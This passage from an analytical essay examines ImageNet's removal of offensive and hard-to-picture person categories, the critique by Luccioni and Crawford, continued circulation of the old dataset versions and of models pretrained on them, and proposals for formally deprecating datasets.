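Some of these changes are harmless, such as when a picture of a "songstress" is now labelled only "singer". But some pictures from "lover" are now only under "bosom", and the "cover girl" pictures left under "G-string" show that the remaining label can be worse than the one removed. "Cover girl" at least described the woman as a person, while "G-string" describes only her underwear. She is now background to a garment, like the women in the clothing categories that Prabhu and Birhane examined. The team's review could not have caught this because "G-string" and "bosom" are not people categories.

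Luccioni and Crawford do not break down the 25,593 pictures by the reason for removing the original category, which makes the figure hard to interpret. If the team dropped a category only because its name was hard to picture, there may be nothing wrong with its photographs. A picture from a category named after a sexual insult is more worrying, because a search engine returned it for that insult and it may be demeaning whatever its other label.

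Deleting every copy automatically would therefore remove many harmless pictures. At two pictures a second, one person could instead review all 25,593 in less than four hours.

### The case against "safe"

Luccioni and Crawford argue that neither of the team's criteria can make a dataset of people acceptable. They object that the team's paper never defines "safe", so readers cannot tell for whom the pictures are supposed to be safe. They also ask whether the adults and children shown naked, unconscious or on an operating table would agree to be in such a popular dataset.

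Yang and colleagues asked 12 graduate students to grade words in a spreadsheet, and the students saw no images. Luccioni and Crawford are therefore partly mistaken, because they write that the team asked the students whether an image was offensive or sensitive. "Model" is an inoffensive word, so the students graded it correctly even if many of the pictures under it are pornographic. Yang and colleagues themselves wrote that a safe grade applies only to the label.

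The complaint about the definition is also only partly right. Yang and colleagues define offensive and sensitive words, and they count a word as safe if it is neither. But they relied on 12 students from one department to judge the words, even though they cite earlier research in which people's ratings of swear words depended on the surrounding dialogue and on the raters' gender and race. The students saw each word with its definition but not in a conversation. The instruction to reject any doubtful word reduced this problem, but it could not help with an insult that none of the students recognised.

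The more serious objection remains even after the mistake is corrected. If "safe" applies only to words, nobody had checked whether the remaining pictures were fit to publish. The team showed workers some of them, including pictures from "birth", but only to record gender, skin colour and age. It could have added a question about nudity or covert photography with little extra work. One person viewing two pictures a second could have checked all 133,697 remaining pictures in about 19 hours.

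Yang and colleagues did not address consent. They call the privacy of the people pictured "outside the scope of our work" and refer readers to other work on it. They were entitled to limit a research paper this way, but they then used its results to decide which pictures to keep distributing, and consent was plainly relevant to that decision.

### The case against "imageable"

Luccioni and Crawford think imageability, a measure the team borrowed from the psychology of language, does not fit the task. They think the team used it because it turned a subjective matter into a number.

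Luccioni and Crawford argue that for many kinds of people, nobody can tell from a picture whether the label is true. "Stranger" and "acquaintance" describe a relation to somebody outside the photograph. A woman holding a child may be an aunt, and a person hanging up laundry need not be a "washerwoman". Labelling someone a "mother" on such evidence treats what she is doing as a fact about who she is. Luccioni and Crawford call this "automated essentialism", the assumption that people have fixed, visible attributes by which others can define them. They add that it harms people by taking away their right to say who they are.

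Yang and colleagues had already conceded that the measure does not quite fit, but the problem may be worse than they acknowledged. The image that makes a kind of person easy to picture is often a stereotype, so a filter that keeps the highest-scoring words may favour the categories with the strongest stereotypes. This would help to explain why "rapper" and "legal representative" remained, though nobody has tested it.

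The argument is less convincing as an objection to every label for a person. A stranger can confirm from a photograph that someone is skiing without guessing at the person's identity. "Skier", "trumpeter" and "gymnast" all passed the team's filter. A better criterion would be whether a stranger could confirm the label from the picture alone. That would remove "daughter" and "ex-president" but keep a label such as "person playing a trumpet", which is similar to the rewording Yang and colleagues suggested for "basketball player".

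Luccioni and Crawford also say that the problem is most obvious in labels for gender and race. In the cleaned version, this applies mainly to gendered labels such as "sister" and "grandma", because the team had removed words for race and ethnicity as sensitive.

A dataset can also avoid the problem by letting people describe themselves. Luccioni and Crawford recommend Casual Conversations, whose paid participants agreed to take part and supplied their own age and gender. This approach also addresses consent, which testing the words used as labels cannot do. It is impractical for millions of pictures from the web, because nobody knows who most of the people in them are.

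### Which version the model makers used

Researchers usually download an image model that somebody else has trained on a large dataset and adapt it to their own task. Luccioni and Crawford therefore looked at timm, the largest library of pretrained computer vision models, and recorded the version of ImageNet used to train 65 of them.

| Version | Categories | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Google's variant of Fall 2011 | 21,843 | 32 |
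| Fall 2011 | 21,841 | 24 |
| Microsoft's variant of Fall 2011 | 21,841 | 6 |
| Reduced version (ImageNet-21K-P) | 11,221 | 2 |
| Winter 2021 | 19,167 | 1 |

Google's variant has two extra categories, "picture" and "bleacher", and Microsoft's lists the categories in a different order. Luccioni and Crawford confirm that Microsoft's still contains the categories that the team removed. The reduced version leaves out categories with fewer than 500 pictures, whether or not their labels are offensive, to reduce the computation needed for training.

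Many of the 65 models are older than the cleaned version, so their makers could not have used it. The 20 models dated 2022 or 2023 are a fairer test. Nine of them used the Fall 2011 version, ten used Google's or Microsoft's variant, and one, MViTv2, used the cleaned version.

Even this comparison slightly exaggerates the neglect, because the library often has several sizes of the same model, which one team trained on the same data. The 20 models belong to only five families, so one could equally say that one family in five used the cleaned version. That share is still low. The sample is small and comes from a single library, but it supports Luccioni and Crawford's conclusion that the field had not adopted the new version. They acknowledge that they could not find out what commercial systems use.

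The effect on the models is less clear. A model trained on the Fall 2011 version has an output for each of the 21,841 categories, including the insults. Somebody who adapts it to recognise, say, plant diseases normally replaces these outputs, so the new model can no longer label anyone a "loser". In an essay on the dataset's versions in *9 Ways To See A Dataset*, Luccioni argues that the biases remain in the model even so and can affect later uses, such as predictive policing.

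This is plausible, since the model keeps most of what it learned about which pictures look alike, but the essay reports no test of it. A researcher could test it by training the same network separately on the Fall 2011 and Winter 2021 versions, adapting both models to a task that involves people, and comparing their mistakes. Until then, it is uncertain how much the old categories harm anyone through the models. The harm to the people in the photographs is more certain, because their pictures are still under the old labels in every copy of the old version.

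### How withdrawn data stay in use

ImageNet's website offers only the Winter 2021 version of the full dataset, so researchers who want the old version have to get it elsewhere. Luccioni and Crawford mention copies on Academic Torrents and Open Data Lab, two sites for sharing datasets. A large company that downloaded the data before January 2019 probably kept its copy. ImageNet's terms of access, as Hugging Face reproduces them, also let researchers pass the data on to colleagues who accept the same terms.

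The old version is also easy to find on Hugging Face, as *imagenet-22k-wds*. In March 2026, Hugging Face's *All the ImageNets*, a list of copies that work with the timm library, showed about 4,930 downloads for it. Two full copies of the cleaned version had 189 and 194, and a reduced copy had 309. One user or automated process can account for many downloads, so these figures don't measure how many people use each version. But the old copy had about seven times as many downloads as the other three together, so it is probably still the more popular choice.

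Other withdrawn datasets have continued to circulate in the same way. In *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021) tracked the later use of two of the datasets withdrawn in 2019, Microsoft's MS-Celeb-1M and Duke University's surveillance footage dataset, DukeMTMC. They collected papers that cited either dataset or something derived from it, and read about a fifth of them to see which ones had used the data. In that sample, papers published in 2020 used MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives 54 times and DukeMTMC or its derivatives 73 times. If the sample is typical, the combined total for 2020 is over 600.

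Some of these researchers may have finished their experiments before the withdrawals in April 2019, but probably not most of them. An earlier post from the same team, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, reported at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC and were published after it was taken down, many of them at the field's most prestigious conferences.

Peng and colleagues explain that withdrawing a dataset can work by making the data unavailable or by persuading people to stop using them. Neither worked for MS-Celeb-1M or DukeMTMC. MS-Celeb-1M was still on two public sites, five derived datasets contained its images, and 20 code repositories offered models trained on it. DukeMTMC itself had become hard to find, but two derived datasets still contained its images. The makers of both datasets had also not clearly told researchers to stop using them.

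Use of MS-Celeb-1M may have declined since. *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) reports only four projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that still used it in December 2022, compared with 21 in the earlier study. But the later count relied on a simple web search, so it could have missed some projects.

Licences did little to control the spread. ImageNet's terms allow only non-commercial research and education, but they do not mention models trained on the pictures. Peng and colleagues found nine GitHub projects that offered such models under licences permitting commercial use. When users asked whether this was allowed, representatives of PyTorch and Keras, two popular software libraries, said it generally was but gave no official answer. Peng and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but it shows how a company can benefit from ImageNet without downloading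 the pictures or agreeing to its terms.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021), a later audit by Birhane, Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe, argues from these findings that closing a dataset after an audit is often a step backwards, because closure does little about the underlying problems. This seems too pessimistic about ImageNet. Removing the pictures from a university's website ended the most public form of the harm, even though copies survived elsewhere.

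### Versions in use in 2025 and 2026

Some researchers now train on the cleaned data. *Ensembling Pruned Attention Heads For Uncertainty-Aware Efficient Transformers* (2025) names the Winter 2021 version and gives its size as 13,153,500 images in 19,167 classes. *Thicker and Quicker* (2025) uses a reduced version with 10,450 categories. According to Hugging Face's page for *imagenet w21 p*, this reduced version comes from the cleaned data.

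Other papers don't make clear which version they used. *Native Segmentation Vision Transformers* (2025) describes training on "ImageNet-22k", with about 16 million images and 22,000 categories. The number of categories suggests the old version, but neither official version has that many images. *LoR-VP* (2025) lists ImageNet-21K with 21,843 categories and cites the original 2009 paper, although that number belongs to Google's variant.

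The old versions persist mainly through pretrained models. *LoR-VP* itself adapts models trained on three of them, with 21,843, 21,841 and 11,221 categories. Three papers from late 2026 also use models from families that Luccioni and Crawford had traced to the old data:

- *Sparse Prototype Code Underlies Classification and Prediction Across Modalities* (2026), from August, includes an ImageNet-21K vision transformer among the 36 models it compares.
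- *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (2026), a benchmark from September, tests at least 11 classifiers that learned from larger versions of ImageNet before their final training on ImageNet-1K.
- *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (2026), from October, uses two such models, BEiT and an ImageNet-21K vision transformer, as the visual part of systems that combine pictures and language.

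These papers are not a representative sample, so they cannot show what share of researchers use each version. They do show why a better download page would not be enough. A researcher who compares a new method with a model from 2020 has a good reason to use that exact model, and never handles the pictures it was trained on. Training a replacement also takes a lot of computing time. The larger models in *Native Segmentation Vision Transformers* took about a week on 16 high-end graphics processors.

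### What formal deprecation would require

Deprecating a dataset means officially declaring that people should no longer use it. In *A Framework for Deprecating Datasets* (2022), Luccioni, Corry and colleagues compared six cases, including ImageNet and 80 Million Tiny Images. Only the curators of Tiny Images had told researchers to stop using the data and delete their copies. Yang and colleagues had advised against training on ImageNet's hard-to-picture categories, but the advice was in their paper, where someone downloading an old copy of the dataset would not see it.

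The framework, which appeared a year after the cleaned version of ImageNet, asks for a public report with six parts. The team could not have followed it, but comparing their work with it shows what was missing.

| Part of the report | What it should contain | What the ImageNet team did |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons | Why the data are going, and whom they could harm | Explained the removal eight months after disabling downloads |
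| Execution plan | How access will end, and which derived datasets are affected | Replaced the download, with no apparent plan for other copies |
| Appeal | A contact and a procedure for objections | Apparently nothing |
| Timeline | Enough notice for users, unless the harm is urgent | Gave no notice, then missed its own deadline |
| Later access | Terms on which people can still study the data | Promised to discuss the question |
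| Publication check | Conferences ask authors to confirm that they used no deprecated data | Not within the team's power |

In the framework's hypothetical example, a research lab emails everyone who applied to download its dataset, explains the problem and asks them to stop using the data. The ImageNet team could have done something similar, because it requires people to log in before downloading the full dataset. An email would have missed people with unofficial copies but reached many of those who had passed copies on.

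Luccioni and colleagues also want each dataset to have a permanent identifier, and a central register to record its status. These would help readers tell versions apart, since "ImageNet-21K" can mean a dataset with 21,841, 21,843 or 19,167 categories. Peng and colleagues found that none of the 38 datasets they checked had a permanent identifier, and in 42 of 446 cases they could not work out which dataset a paper had used. Information about the cleaned version also gets lost. A user who uploaded a copy to Hugging Face called it the entire dataset and added that "for some reason it only had ~19K classes instead of 21K".

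Websites that host datasets could do much of this work. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) proposes that they assign a new version number whenever a file changes and, after a dataset is withdrawn, keep a page explaining why. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) also proposes letting government agencies, industry groups and public-interest groups deprecate a dataset when its makers have abandoned it or are badly placed to judge it. Under either proposal, somebody other than the ImageNet team could put a clear warning on the Fall 2011 copies.

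Deleting those copies altogether would prevent later comparisons between versions. Luccioni and Crawford could count the 25,593 surviving pictures only by comparing the cleaned version with the old one. This is a good argument for the framework's provision for later access.

The publication check is the most promising part, because researchers want their papers accepted. But it would miss most of the recent cases if it covered only datasets. Researchers using BEiT in 2026 could truthfully confirm that they had not used the Fall 2011 version, because BEiT's makers had trained the model on it years earlier. Conferences would also have to ask about pretrained models, and the models' download pages would have to list the exact version each was trained on.

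Luccioni and colleagues describe a settlement in which the US Federal Trade Commission went further, requiring Ever, a photo storage app company, to delete photographs and the models it had developed with its users' pictures. Ever had deceived its customers, so the case is not a close parallel to ImageNet. Deleting the old models trained on ImageNet would disrupt a great deal of research and do little for the people photographed, whose pictures would remain in copies of the dataset. Warning people about those copies and restricting access to them would help more and disrupt less research.
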